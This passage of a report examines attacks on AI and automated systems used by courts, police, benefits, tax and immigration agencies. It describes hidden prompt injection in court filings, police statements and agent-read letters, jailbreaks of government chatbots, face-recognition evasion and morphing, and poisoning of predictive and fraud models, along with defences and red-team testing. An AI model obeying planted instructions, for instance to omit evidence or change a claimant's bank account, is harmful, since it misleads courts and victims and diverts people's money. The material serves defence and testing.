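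The National Council of Justice recommends almost the opposite for tools that summarise, classify or search. It considers text that looks like a ruling inappropriate for these tools, and suggests blocking or flagging phrases such as "condeno" ("I condemn"). A filter built on that advice would flag the chapter that the template requests. The template is for drafting decisions, while the council's advice on such phrases covers tools with narrower purposes, so the two documents don't strictly conflict. But the template fits badly with the rest of the note, where CIJMG tells judges never to let an AI weigh the facts or decide the merits, and to ask a party about a hidden prompt before imposing this fine.

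The template saves a busy judge time, and nothing in the draft takes effect until the judge signs it. It also makes the AI quote the hidden command, so the judge can see what the accusation is about. But asking the AI whether it obeyed is of little use, since a model that followed a hidden instruction may also follow it when writing the report. A draft that already contains the maximum fine also encourages the judge to start from there. In Parauapebas, the judge chose half the maximum after weighing the lack of harm.

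An attacker could exploit the template. For example, the landlord could email the tenant a letter containing a hidden command, which the tenant then files as evidence. The AI would find the command, wrongly name the tenant as the person who inserted it, and draft a maximum fine against them.

The template is nevertheless spreading. In July 2026, a month after the council's note, the intelligence centre of the state courts in Acre (CIJAC) adopted CIJMG's note in its *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026). Courts that use the template could keep the report and delete the chapter with the penalty. According to TRT4, Galileu worked this way in Parauapebas, giving the technical facts without proposing a sanction and leaving the judge to find out who was responsible.

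## Attacks on police face recognition, forensic tools and report-writing software

Police may use software to pick out a suspect and summarise witness statements before a criminal case reaches court. Police forces publish accuracy tests of some of these tools, but the people in these tests behave normally and do not try to beat the software. The main British study of live face recognition measured only accuracy.

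### The National Physical Laboratory study

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the NEC software that police in London and South Wales use. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, describes how 405 volunteers mixed with the crowds passing police cameras on five days in the summer of 2022. The crowds came to roughly 130,000 people. Researchers later replayed the video against a watch list of 178,000 custody photographs, with and without the volunteers' own pictures, and calculated two rates:

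recognition rate = listed volunteers' walks that trigger a correct alert / all their walks

false-alert rate = unlisted volunteers' walks that trigger an alert / all their walks

Each rate rests on about 4,000 walks, and both depend heavily on where the police set the similarity threshold for an alert.

| Threshold | Recognition rate | False-alert rate, list of 178,000 | Estimated false-alert rate, list of 10,000 |
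|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | below 0.004% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

The last column is closer to real use, since London's lists had fewer than 10,000 pictures and a shorter list gives fewer chances of a false match. With looser face detection settings, recognition at the default of 0.60 rose to 89% and false alerts rose to 0.017%, which would mean about six false alerts on a day when 36,000 people walk past.

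The Metropolitan Police have said that the study found no significant bias at 0.60 or above. Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, objects that this claim rests on just seven false matches, which he calls "a weak statistical basis", according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. (Strictly, seven volunteers caused 12 false alerts between them.)

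He is right that seven is too few. At 0.56, which produced more errors, 22 of the 33 volunteers with false alerts were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. Mansfield reports that this imbalance is statistically significant. At 0.60, none of the seven was white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks. If ethnicity made no difference, that would happen only about 1.5% of the time (0.55⁷). This rough figure overstates the evidence of bias because the comparison was chosen after the results were known, and the study's own test found no significant imbalance at 0.60. But a sample this small can't show that the bias seen at 0.56 has gone.

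Contrary to another of Fussey's claims, the study did assess false matches at 0.64, the setting the police use, and found none. By the 3/n rule, no false alerts in 4,000 walks puts the upper bound on the false alert rate at 0.075% for the large list, or about 0.004% for a list of 10,000. However, the walks weren't independent, because the same few faces tend to cause the errors. If each volunteer's walks always gave the same result, there would be only 405 independent trials, and the bound would be about ten times higher. For a crowd of 36,000 and a list of 10,000, the upper bound would rise from about two false alerts to 15.

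### What the study did not test

The researchers told the volunteers to walk through the camera's field of view and not to look down at their phones. They left out photographs of people in face masks. Mansfield acknowledges that some people in a real crowd avoid showing their faces, by accident or on purpose, but the study was about the faces that the software processed. The recognition rates therefore apply to wanted people who make no effort to hide. The study also did not include anyone trying to resemble a person on the watch list.

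Some of the results suggest that hiding from the cameras might be easy. On the most crowded day, the cameras recognised 91% of listed volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the view. In a separate test, five photographs taken on the type of phone that officers carry scored only 0.55 to 0.64 against the right person, mostly because of glare on glasses. That test had no threshold, so the right person still came top of the list, but a live camera with a threshold of 0.64 could have missed them. A wanted person can probably cause this kind of glare deliberately.

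Later tests have the same gap because their volunteers also cooperated. The National Physical Laboratory (2026), for example, reused the 2022 data to evaluate a rival product, Corsight's Apollo 4. This makes the products easier to compare.

### Evasion, impersonation and morphing

**Evasion** of a face recognition camera means preventing a match with one's own picture. In 2019, for example, a man covered his face as he passed police cameras in Romford, east London. Officers stopped him, photographed him and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour. Like him, many people who hide from a camera may simply want privacy.

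**Impersonation** means causing a match with somebody else. The masks and deepfakes that ID.me found in unemployment claims are real cases. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a subtler method, printing patterned spectacle frames that made software identify a male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich. The researchers knew the software's inner workings, and the software had to choose among at most 143 people, so the result is weak evidence about searches of a police list of 10,000. A criminal might also impersonate a listed person to send officers after a decoy, but this seems to have only been proposed so far.

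**Morphing** means blending two people's faces into one photograph that matches both. If a passport office accepts the picture, both people can travel on one genuine passport. Phone apps can make morphs, and the attack works best when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and race.

Suppose a border gate accepts any similarity score above 0.60 (the scores here are invented). Anna and Beth each score 0.85 against their own photographs and 0.20 against each other's. The morph's list of numbers lies between theirs, so Anna scores 0.68 against it and Beth 0.66, and the gate accepts both. Raising the threshold to 0.70 would stop them, but also honest travellers whose faces have changed since their passport photograph.

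Morphing attacks have also been observed. In 2018 activists from the German group Peng! obtained a real passport with a photo that blended one member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Ngan and Grother (2025) cite this case and cases from Slovenia in the NIST guidance *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*. They say nobody knows how common morphs are, and that the known cases came to light through traditional border and immigration procedures.

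### How testers measure these attacks

Under the international standard ISO/IEC 30107, a presentation attack requires an intention to interfere with the system's policy. The term covers both a mask of another person and a disguise. Part 3 of the standard sets out how to test detectors and defines two main error rates:

APCER = attacks of one type that the detector accepts as genuine / all attacks of that type

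BPCER = genuine presentations that the detector flags as attacks / all genuine presentations

Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of attack because an average can hide a weakness. Suppose a detector misses 1% of 900 printed photographs and 60% of 100 masks. Overall, it misses 69 attacks out of 1,000, or about 7%, but an attacker who knows about the weakness can wear a mask and succeed 60% of the time.

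NIST found differences of this kind when it tested 82 detection programs from 45 developers. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports that several developers' programs were good at detecting printed or replayed photographs and flexible silicone masks, but every program had high error rates on some other types of attack. A determined attacker might well do better than the attacks in the test, because those were all of publicly known types that developers could have prepared for, and NIST used stored images that did not adapt to the defences. However, NIST didn't test systems that use depth cameras or ask people to respond to a prompt, and these may be harder to fool.

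A morph needs a different test because the passport photograph is manipulated, while the person at the border gate shows the camera a real face. NIST's *FATE MORPH* reports a morph miss rate and a false detection rate, which correspond to APCER and BPCER. It also measures how often face recognition software matches a morph to both people whose faces it combines.

Detectors that examine only the suspect photograph look for traces of blending. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that such detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when developers set them to flag one genuine photograph in 100. Some have since become very good at catching morphs made with software they trained on, but their detection rate can drop below 40% with unfamiliar software, according to Help Net Security's *New NIST guide explains how to detect morphed images*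 (2025). The lower figure is safer to plan with because an attacker can choose software the detector hasn't seen.

Other detectors compare the suspect photograph with a second one known to be genuine, such as a picture taken at the gate. They are more consistent across morphing tools. One of the leading programs would catch about 72% of morphs with a false alarm rate of one in 100, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (2026). Leading developers' ordinary face recognition products now fail to recognise people far less often than they did seven years ago, but morphs still fool them almost as easily.

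False alarms limit how far a passport office can rely on such a detector. If an office receives 10,000 renewals a day and one contains a morph, a false-alarm rate of 1% means staff must investigate about 100 innocent applicants a day, and the detector still misses the morph on more than a quarter of days. Ngan and Grother suggest setting the threshold so that staff can handle the alarms. They more strongly recommend having a trusted attendant take the photographs instead of letting applicants supply their own. This closes the easiest route to a morphed passport without the need to detect morphs. An unattended photo booth is less secure because someone could hold a tablet showing a morph up to its camera.

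### Why a watch list and a passport gate need different defences

A face recognition camera on the street compares passers-by with a watchlist, while a passport gate checks only whether the traveller is the person in the document. An attacker therefore tries to avoid a match on the street but to get a false match at the gate.

| | Watch-list camera | Passport gate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical attacker | A wanted person who wants to avoid a match | Someone using another person's passport who wants a match |
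| Error that helps the attacker | A missed match | A false match |
| Error that harms innocent people | A false match, after which officers may stop them | A missed match, after which they wait for an officer |
| Effect of a higher threshold | Evasion gets easier, but there are fewer false alerts | Impersonation gets harder, but the gate rejects more honest travellers |

Detecting disguises is useful at a gate, where an officer can ask a traveller to take off sunglasses, but it would be nearly useless on Oxford Street in July, when many ordinary people wear hats and sunglasses. The ISO definition depends on intent, which a camera can't detect. To learn how well disguises hide wanted people, police would need the kind of test described earlier, with volunteers in disguise.

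One defence at an airport gate can also weaken another. Ngan and Grother describe an airport that adds a morph detector and finds that its gates reject too many honest travellers. The airport could compensate by making its face matching less strict, but would then let in more impostors who don't use morphed photos. It therefore needs to test the detector and the face matching together.

Police forces also have reasons to want more matches. British forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, as Mark Wilding and Daniel Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The system searches more than 19 million custody photographs for matches to a picture of a suspect. A force that judges a tool by the number of names it produces will tend to accept more false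 matches, which makes it easier to frame someone with a doctored picture.

### Language models in police case files

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models within five years. They include summarising intelligence, drafting witness statements and redacting files, and some forces are already testing these uses. The paper identifies 17 ways such tools could push a weak case forward or hold a strong one back, most of them ordinary mistakes. When Hertfordshire police tested one tool, for example, it added to a witness statement that a woman had brown hair and was of average height, although nobody had described her in the interview.

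In 2025 the authorities banned Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a match in Birmingham, partly on the basis of police intelligence that mentioned an earlier match against West Ham. That match never took place, and the chief constable later said the error came from Microsoft's Copilot. Nobody had attacked the system, but false information from a language model still got past human checks and reached an official decision. Mistakes like this matter to a threat model because planted information might get through in the same way.

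The paper's examples of deliberate attacks are hypothetical. In one, police use a tool to remove sensitive details from files before sharing them. An attacker gets the tool to reveal which categories of information it removes, then uses prompt injection to take one off the list, such as witnesses' addresses. The defendant then receives a file that looks properly redacted but shows where a witness lives.

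A dishonest officer could also use the attack in reverse, adding a category so that the tool blacks out a passage that helps the defence. The court would see only a black bar like all the others. Ordinary software can help with the first attack by searching the finished file for every address the police hold for their witnesses. That search can't recognise a passage that would help the defence, so a person who knows the case has to compare the redacted file with the original.

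Software that writes reports from body-camera audio may be open to a spoken version of prompt injection, though this attack has also only been proposed. During an arrest, a suspect could say a sentence meant for the model, and the transcript would carry it into the prompt. The officer would hear it too, which makes the attack easier to notice than hidden white text, but might take it for rambling.

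### One document from the police to the court

Suppose a man hits someone with a bottle outside a pub, and his friend emails the police a witness statement that includes, in white text, an instruction for any AI to leave out the bottle. Each step in this hypothetical case is based on a task or a risk that Calder and colleagues describe.

1. An officer asks a language model to summarise five witness statements. The model follows the hidden line, and its summary says that the man threw a punch.
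2. The officer uses this summary to prepare the case summary for the prosecution.
3. The prosecutor relies on the case summary and chooses a less serious charge than the bottle would justify.
4. The man pleads guilty, so there is no trial and no witness gives evidence. The prosecutor describes the offence to the magistrates from the case summary, and they pass a lighter sentence.
5. Probation staff later use the same account to judge how dangerous he is.

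According to official figures, defendants plead guilty in 73% of cases in the magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases.

Scanning for hidden text, as Brazilian courts do, would not help the magistrates here, because the white letters are in the friend's email and the case summary contains only visible text. The police have to catch the instruction when the statement arrives, because no later document contains it. The prosecutor, magistrates and probation staff aren't independent checks either. They may disagree with the summary's conclusions, but they won't notice that it leaves out the bottle, because they have never heard of it.

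The defence lawyer has the other statements but little reason to mention the bottle, so the victim is the person most likely to object. If the victim's friend had instead planted a false mention of a bottle in the summary, the defence would have a strong reason to find it. Even then, a lawyer who trusted the summary might advise the client to plead guilty.

No case of this kind is publicly known, so the full route is hypothetical, although litigants have already hidden instructions in court filings. Keeping every draft would help investigators find the point at which the bottle disappeared. In Hertfordshire, officers had to disclose every version of the tool's transcripts and statements, which made more work for police and prosecutors. A simpler safeguard is to use fewer summaries. Calder and colleagues argue that developers and users should ask why they can't present the relevant information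 in its raw form.

### Fabricated recordings and pictures

In September 2025 a California judge threw out a housing lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. Litigants have also called genuine recordings fake. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded remarks by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, but the judge rejected the argument.

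Police face recognition can make a forged picture more convincing. Suppose somebody gives detectives a fabricated security-camera picture that shows an innocent man at a burglary, and the software correctly matches it to his custody photograph. The match shows only that the forger used his face, but detectives could mistake it for evidence that the picture is real. They therefore need to establish where a picture came from before they search with it, for example by collecting the original recording from the camera's owner.

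### Phone-extraction and DNA software

Police use extraction software to copy and organise the contents of a seized phone. The software has to read files that the phone's owner controls, so there is a trust boundary between the phone and the police computer. In April 2021 Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, demonstrated that a specially made file on a phone could run code on a computer scanning it with software from Cellebrite, a leading supplier. His demonstration only displayed a message, but he said such code could alter the report on that phone, as well as earlier and later reports on other phones. Marlinspike had a quarrel with Cellebrite, which had advertised that it could read Signal messages. No suspect is publicly known to have used the attack. Examiners can limit the damage by scanning each phone on a freshly installed system and keeping finished reports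 on another computer.

DNA software helps when a sample mixes material from several people. It compares two explanations and calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(DNA results if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA results if an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio of one million means that the results are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. The analyst usually has to tell the program how many people contributed, and changing that number can change the ratio. An analyst could run the program with several numbers and report only the most incriminating result. This insider attack is hypothetical, and a log of every run would expose it. Defendants have sought access to the source code of such programs to look for errors.

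Insiders have manipulated the data that laboratories rely on. In 2024 the Colorado Bureau of Investigation announced that one of its DNA analysts had altered or left out data in hundreds of cases. Software cannot correct for results that an analyst deleted before it ran.

Attacks through the DNA itself exist only as demonstrations. In 2017 researchers at the University of Washington added a flaw to a DNA analysis program, then used malicious code stored in a strand of synthetic DNA to take over the computer that analysed it. The method depends on reading the DNA letter by letter, whereas standard police profiling measures the lengths of certain sections, so it poses little threat to most crime laboratories today.

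### Skewed data in predictive tools

Predictive policing tools learn from recorded crime, and police officers decide much of what goes into the records. The *Los Angeles Times* found that the city's police had recorded nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences in the year to September 2013. Officers and their managers have an obvious motive to misrecord crimes, because it makes the crime figures look better. The finding doesn't show that anyone wanted to mislead a predictive tool.

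In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed the effect of skewed records by running a published predictive policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. If officers then record more drug crime where the algorithm sends them, the next data will be even more skewed.

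Deliberate poisoning of these tools by outsiders is still hypothetical. A gang of burglars might report false break-ins on one side of a city for months so that the tool moves patrols away from the other side. A single false emergency call on the night of the burglary would take much less effort, and its effect is easier to predict. An officer who wants more patrols in a particular area could poison the data more easily than the gang, by entering false records directly. Police forces can look for both kinds of poisoning by checking a random sample of records against what really happened, including some from areas where the tool predicts little crime.

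## Attacks on benefits, tax, immigration and public information systems

Models that score benefit claims for fraud, like predictive policing tools, learn from records of whom officials investigated in the past. Agencies keep most of these models secret, but journalists have examined the workings of one that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, spent two years obtaining a city's model for scoring welfare recipients, along with its code and the data behind it. The model took 315 inputs about each recipient, including age, gender, roommates, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It ran these inputs through 500 decision trees, which are short chains of questions such as "Is your gender female?" Each tree adjusted the score to correct the errors of the trees before it. The city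 ranked its roughly 30,000 recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 a year from the top of the list.

The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks found that about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, deliberately or by mistake, so about 32% of the people the model selected would have broken one, and roughly two in three would not have.

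To see what raised a score, the reporters made two copies of the data, set one trait to a different value in each, and ran both through the model. People were about 2.2 times as likely to score in the top 10% when their Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. Age affected scores the most, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

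A fraudster with the same file could run the same experiment to find a profile that scores low. Agencies can't count on secrecy, since Rotterdam had refused to release its training data but accidentally left it in the code of a web page of charts. Someone using stolen identities can also choose a 50-year-old's to get a lower score, an option that an honest 22-year-old doesn't have.

### Learning what triggers a check

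Most gangs never see the model, but they can learn from how the agency responds to their claims. Suppose a gang files 100 claims, half of them with a recent change of address. The agency checks 15 of those and three of the others, so the gang leaves address changes out of its next 100 claims. This requires only stolen identities and some patience, so it is probably the easiest method for anyone working at scale. For a single claimant, making a false statement is easier.

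Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag requests for advances, which are payments to people waiting for their first instalment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. In its register entry for the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department withholds the model's design, its data and how often staff use it. The department mixes a random sample of requests with the ones the model flags, and doesn't tell staff which are which.

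Random checks make it harder for a fraudster to learn about the model from a single claim, but they barely slow a gang that compares many. If the agency also checked 2% of claims at random, each half of the gang's experiment would gain about one check, and the difference between the halves would remain. Random checks are more useful for catching fraud tailored to the model, because no false detail lowers the chance of being picked. They also help the agency monitor whether the model still works. Checks chosen by DWP's model find fraud about three times as often as random checks. If that ratio fell towards one, fraudsters might have learned to avoid the model.

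Even with a threefold improvement, most of the people under suspicion are honest. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, puts fraud and error at between nothing and £60 million of the £800 million advanced in 2024–25, or at most 7.5%. If the share of fraudulent requests is similar, at most about 22% of the model's referrals are fraudulent.

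The harm to them is usually small, since a member of staff makes the decision and the median delay is one day. The direct benefit is also small. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the model has saved an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising letters to Parliament, reports that the model led staff to reject about 7,000 requests over three years. DWP says the model has also helped to more than halve the estimated scale of this fraud.

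### How a stricter model hits honest claimants

The invented benefits model from the start adds 0.5 points to a claim's score for each other claim paid into the same bank account and 0.3 for each change of address. It sends claims that score 2 or more to an investigator. Suppose a gang has six claims paid into each account, with no changes of address. Each claim scores 2.5, so the agency catches them. The gang then switches to three claims per account, which score 1.0 each and get through.

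The agency responds by lowering the threshold to 1. It now also investigates a woman who has moved between refuges four times (a score of 1.2) and three adults in one family who share an account (1.0 each). The gang opens more accounts, pays one claim into each, and scores zero. The agency no longer catches the gang but still investigates the woman and the family.

DWP acknowledges that fraudulent requests can resemble legitimate ones from a particular group, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances. This could cause imbalances like those in its 2024–25 figures. Its fraud model referred foreign nationals more often than British ones, but staff were no more likely to reject those referrals. It also referred older claimants more often than those aged 35 to 44, although referrals of older claimants were less often correct. Nobody has shown that fraudsters caused either pattern. DWP decided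 to keep using the model and retrain it. The IMA, a British watchdog for citizens' rights, also looked into the concerns about nationality and took no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

A red team can test a model that flags claims for fraud checks by sending made-up claims to a shadow copy. The team should see only what a gang would see, which is whether a check followed and how long payment took. The useful result is the number of claims the team needs to send before most of its frauds get through. The agency should then try its planned countermeasure on past honest claims to see which claimants it would newly flag.

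Careful testing can still miss unfairness that appears in real use. Amsterdam built Smart Check, a simpler model with 15 data points, and tried it on live applications from April to July 2023, according to the City of Amsterdam. The city had already revised the model after finding bias in tests. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some bias, including against women, remained in the pilot, and that the city abandoned the system.

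### Remote identity checks

An agency can make stolen identities less useful by checking that the claimant is the person named on the claim. Typically, the claimant photographs a passport and films their face with a phone. Software compares the two and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. Immigration services can use the same kind of check to link a visa to its holder.

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a fake face to a working camera. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false video into the software in place of the camera's signal. A detector that looks for mask edges or screen glare may miss an injection attack because no mask or screen was in front of the camera. Asking the applicant to turn their head defeats an old recording, but not necessarily software that puts a victim's face over the attacker's in real time.

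The two attacks also have different costs. Suppose a convincing mask costs $300 per victim, while an injection set-up costs $6,000 and then $5 per victim. For n victims, injection is cheaper when

6,000 + 5n < 300n

n > 20.3

A person impersonating one relative would choose the mask, and a gang with 500 stolen passports would choose injection.

Official figures are much better for presentation attacks than for injection attacks. The 80,000 attempts that ID.me found in late 2020 included deepfakes, but the total doesn't show how many, if any, were injection attacks. NIST's test of 82 detection programs covered only presentation attacks. An agency that relies on a supplier's good result in such a test therefore knows little about how well the product resists injection.

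To make injection harder, an app can check that the video comes from the phone's own camera and that nobody has modified the phone. Some honest people will fail because their phones are old, so the agency needs another route, such as an appointment at an office. Attackers will try that route too. They may also avoid the camera by paying someone to pass the check honestly and hand over the account, or by persuading a helpline to reset a login, and these are likely to be the cheapest routes in many cases.

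In the worst case, a gang collects benefits in hundreds of people's names, and the real people can't claim because the agency's records show they already have. In immigration, a stranger could work or travel using somebody else's immigration status. A proper test needs actors with masks, engineers with modified phones and callers to the helpline. It also needs honest volunteers with cheap phones and bad lighting, or the agency won't know how many honest people it is turning away.

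### Chatbots that answer questions

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services. It retrieves passages from official guidance, and a language model from Anthropic writes the answer. The most likely attacker is a user who wants a screenshot of an embarrassing answer, and the easiest method is to try prompts until one produces it.

In two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,500 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) counts 508 jailbreak attempts, about one question in 50, and reports that the chatbot's safeguards stopped them all. With no successes in 508 attempts, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below 0.6% at 95% confidence. However, many of these attempts probably came from curious people who soon gave up, and the count would not include a successful attack that nobody noticed.

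The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two layers of safeguards in the tool. One blocks unsuitable questions before the model writes anything, and the other checks the finished answer before the user sees it. These safeguards make the tool slower, with an average wait of 10.7 seconds. Users liked seeing an answer appear as the model writes it, but to offer this the team would have to redesign some safeguards, presumably because software can't check an unfinished answer.

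Professional testers have also attacked GOV.UK Chat. Before the first pilot, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) disclosed that internal testers had jailbroken the tool. The AI Security Institute, a government body, later tested a newer version, as did the testers who carried out a standard IT health check. Both found it resilient but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attack would fail, according to the tool's register entry, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*. The entry doesn't give the number of attempts or hours of testing.

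The tool's narrow design may protect the public more than its filters do. It retrieves only published guidance, excludes types of document likely to contain personal data, and has no access to anyone's benefit or tax file. A user who jailbreaks it mostly affects their own conversation. The worst outcome for other people is wrong advice that makes them miss a deadline or a payment, and this can happen without an attack. The team's latest figure is that 90% of answers are accurate, and the rest often address only part of the question.

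*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency tested two public chatbots before launch. The team wrote 1,600 basic prompts on topics such as hate speech, medical advice and domestic politics, some of them in Singlish, the local form of English. It then used standard attack templates to turn each prompt into 21 harder ones, 33,600 in total. Software sent the prompts to the complete chatbots, including their filters, and a language model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

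The paper gives no pass rates, but reports that the tests exposed risks early enough for developers to fix them. Goh and colleagues wanted a rough check against attacks that a reasonably knowledgeable user might try, and they warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk. Like other fixed tests, this one works best for rejecting a weak chatbot. Attacks that work in one language don't always work in another. In IMDA's 2026 exercise, Vietnamese testers quickly found a weakness in their own language, but the same approach worked much less well on the Malay version.

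### Agents that can change a record

Governments are trying out AI agents that can fill in forms and take other actions. Singapore's government and Google tested several over about four months from August 2025, including one that guided people through applications for social assistance. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) lists indirect prompt injection, through the web pages or documents an agent reads, as the most prominent cybersecurity risk.

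Suppose a benefits agency lets an agent read the letters on a claimant's file and update it. A fraudster posing as the claimant's landlord sends in a letter with a hidden instruction to change the bank account that receives the rent. The agent follows the instruction and changes the record, and an ordinary payment program sends next month's rent to the fraudster. A chatbot that followed the same instruction might only give a strange answer, which the claimant could ignore. The claimant may not find out about the changed record until the landlord complains. By then other agencies may have copied the new details, so correcting the original record won't be enough.

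The attacker also no longer needs to see a reply. An output filter can defeat a chatbot attack aimed at stealing an address by removing the address, but filtering an agent's messages does not stop the agent from changing the database. The agency has to control the agent's actions. It could let the agent open only the file of the claimant it is helping, and have ordinary software block any new bank account until the claimant confirms it through a phone number already on record. It should also keep the old bank details so that staff can restore them.

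The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore suggests requiring approval before riskier actions, and allowing review afterwards where staff can reverse the result and people can get redress. Staff could review a corrected street name afterwards, but a change of bank account needs prior approval because the money may be gone before anyone reviews the change.

A red team therefore has to compare the whole database before and after each attack. If testers ask the agent to update a phone number and check only the phone number, they will miss an attack that also changed the bank account. Similarly, Korean and Singaporean researchers found across 12 realistic tasks that agents could finish the job and still mishandle data, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

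### When a fraud check stops people's benefits

In 2025 HMRC, Britain's tax authority, stopped child benefit for thousands of families who were entitled to it. It was looking for parents who had moved abroad without telling it, and used airline data from the Home Office to find people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a fairly successful pilot in 2024. In the pilot, experienced staff checked tax records for signs of a job in Britain before contacting anyone, which removed 12% of the matches.

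HMRC had only temporary staff for the full launch and judged this check too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025 and suspended each family's payments immediately. For most European destinations, parents got a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions. Some families had never left the UK. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions one whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the land border from the Republic, so no flight record showed their return.

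HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), later told MPs that about 14,400 of the families were eligible and 9,300 were not, and that the exercise had protected about £60 million. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible. These errors occurred without an attacker, but a vindictive former partner could, in principle, exploit automatic suspension to stop someone's benefit by booking a flight in their name.

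An invented example shows the trade-off in such a policy. An agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and each pays £100 a month for ten months. A loose check flags 60% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones, while a strict check flags 80% and 6%. With either check, the agency stops payment at once, and one in ten of the honest people flagged gives up before proving their case. The last column shows the strict check with a month's notice before payment stops and a simpler form. The share of flagged honest people who give up falls to one in 50, but one in ten flagged fraudsters convinces the agency that their claim is honest.

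| | Loose check | Strict check | Strict check, with notice and a simpler form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest people flagged | 1,980 | 5,940 | 5,940 |
| Honest people who lose the benefit | 198 | 594 | 119 |
| Frauds stopped | 600 | 800 | 720 |
| Money kept from fraudsters | £600,000 | £800,000 | £648,000 |
| Money honest people lose | £198,000 | £594,000 | £107,000 |

Moving from the loose check to the strict one keeps another £200,000 from fraudsters but also denies another £396,000 to people who are owed it. An agency that counts every stopped claim as fraud would record the whole £596,000 as a saving. If the gang then adapts and the strict check catches only 600 frauds again, it stops no more fraud than the loose check did but still denies the extra £396,000 to eligible claimants. With notice and a simpler form, the strict check stops more fraud than the loose one and denies less money to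 eligible claimants, although it stops fewer frauds than it would without those changes.

Since March 2026, HMRC has checked tax records first, then given parents a month to reply before suspending payments. Almost half of the first 650 or so cases it closed were ineligible, compared with 39% in the earlier round. During the first launch, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and it thinks this explains why it confirmed a smaller share as ineligible than in the pilot. Some of those callers may have been lying, so easier proof probably makes false claims harder to catch.

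If a benefit is a single payment, such as a Universal Credit advance, the agency has to check quickly before paying, because a fraudster would otherwise already have the money. For both single and ongoing payments, the result depends heavily on how many honest people give up, which the agency can estimate by visiting a random sample of those who never replied.

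## Human review and training as defences

In most of the systems described so far, an official checks the AI's output before it takes effect. In the imaginary court, for example, a clerk confirms every label before a filing joins a queue. This kind of human review is prominent in both Brazilian and English guidance.

CIJMG makes the strongest claim for human review in its note to judges in Minas Gerais, which argues that staff "neutralise" any injection that has got past the filters when they critically read and fully validate the AI's text. A court could then rely on its clerks to make up for a mediocre filter, but only if they see the source document, have time to read it, recognise a manipulated summary and are willing to overrule the tool.

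### Seeing the source and having time to read it

CIJMG asks staff to check AI-written text. They would probably catch a draft that grants a request nobody made, but they would not catch the earlier example summary that leaves out Friday's eviction, because nothing in the summary points to the missing date. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has a stricter rule for England and Wales, where judges "must always read the underlying documents". A judge who does this will find the date whatever the summary contains, but will save little reading time, which is usually the main reason for having a summary.

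If the imaginary court has ten clerks, each handles 40 of the 400 daily filings and has about ten minutes for each in a seven-hour day. If a filing takes 40 minutes to read properly, a clerk who reads ten has 20 minutes left for the other 30. Real courts can also be short of time. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report in *Courts of Tomorrow* that the average trial judge in their Pakistani study decides 115 cases a month and spends 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments. That is about 37 minutes of this work per case.

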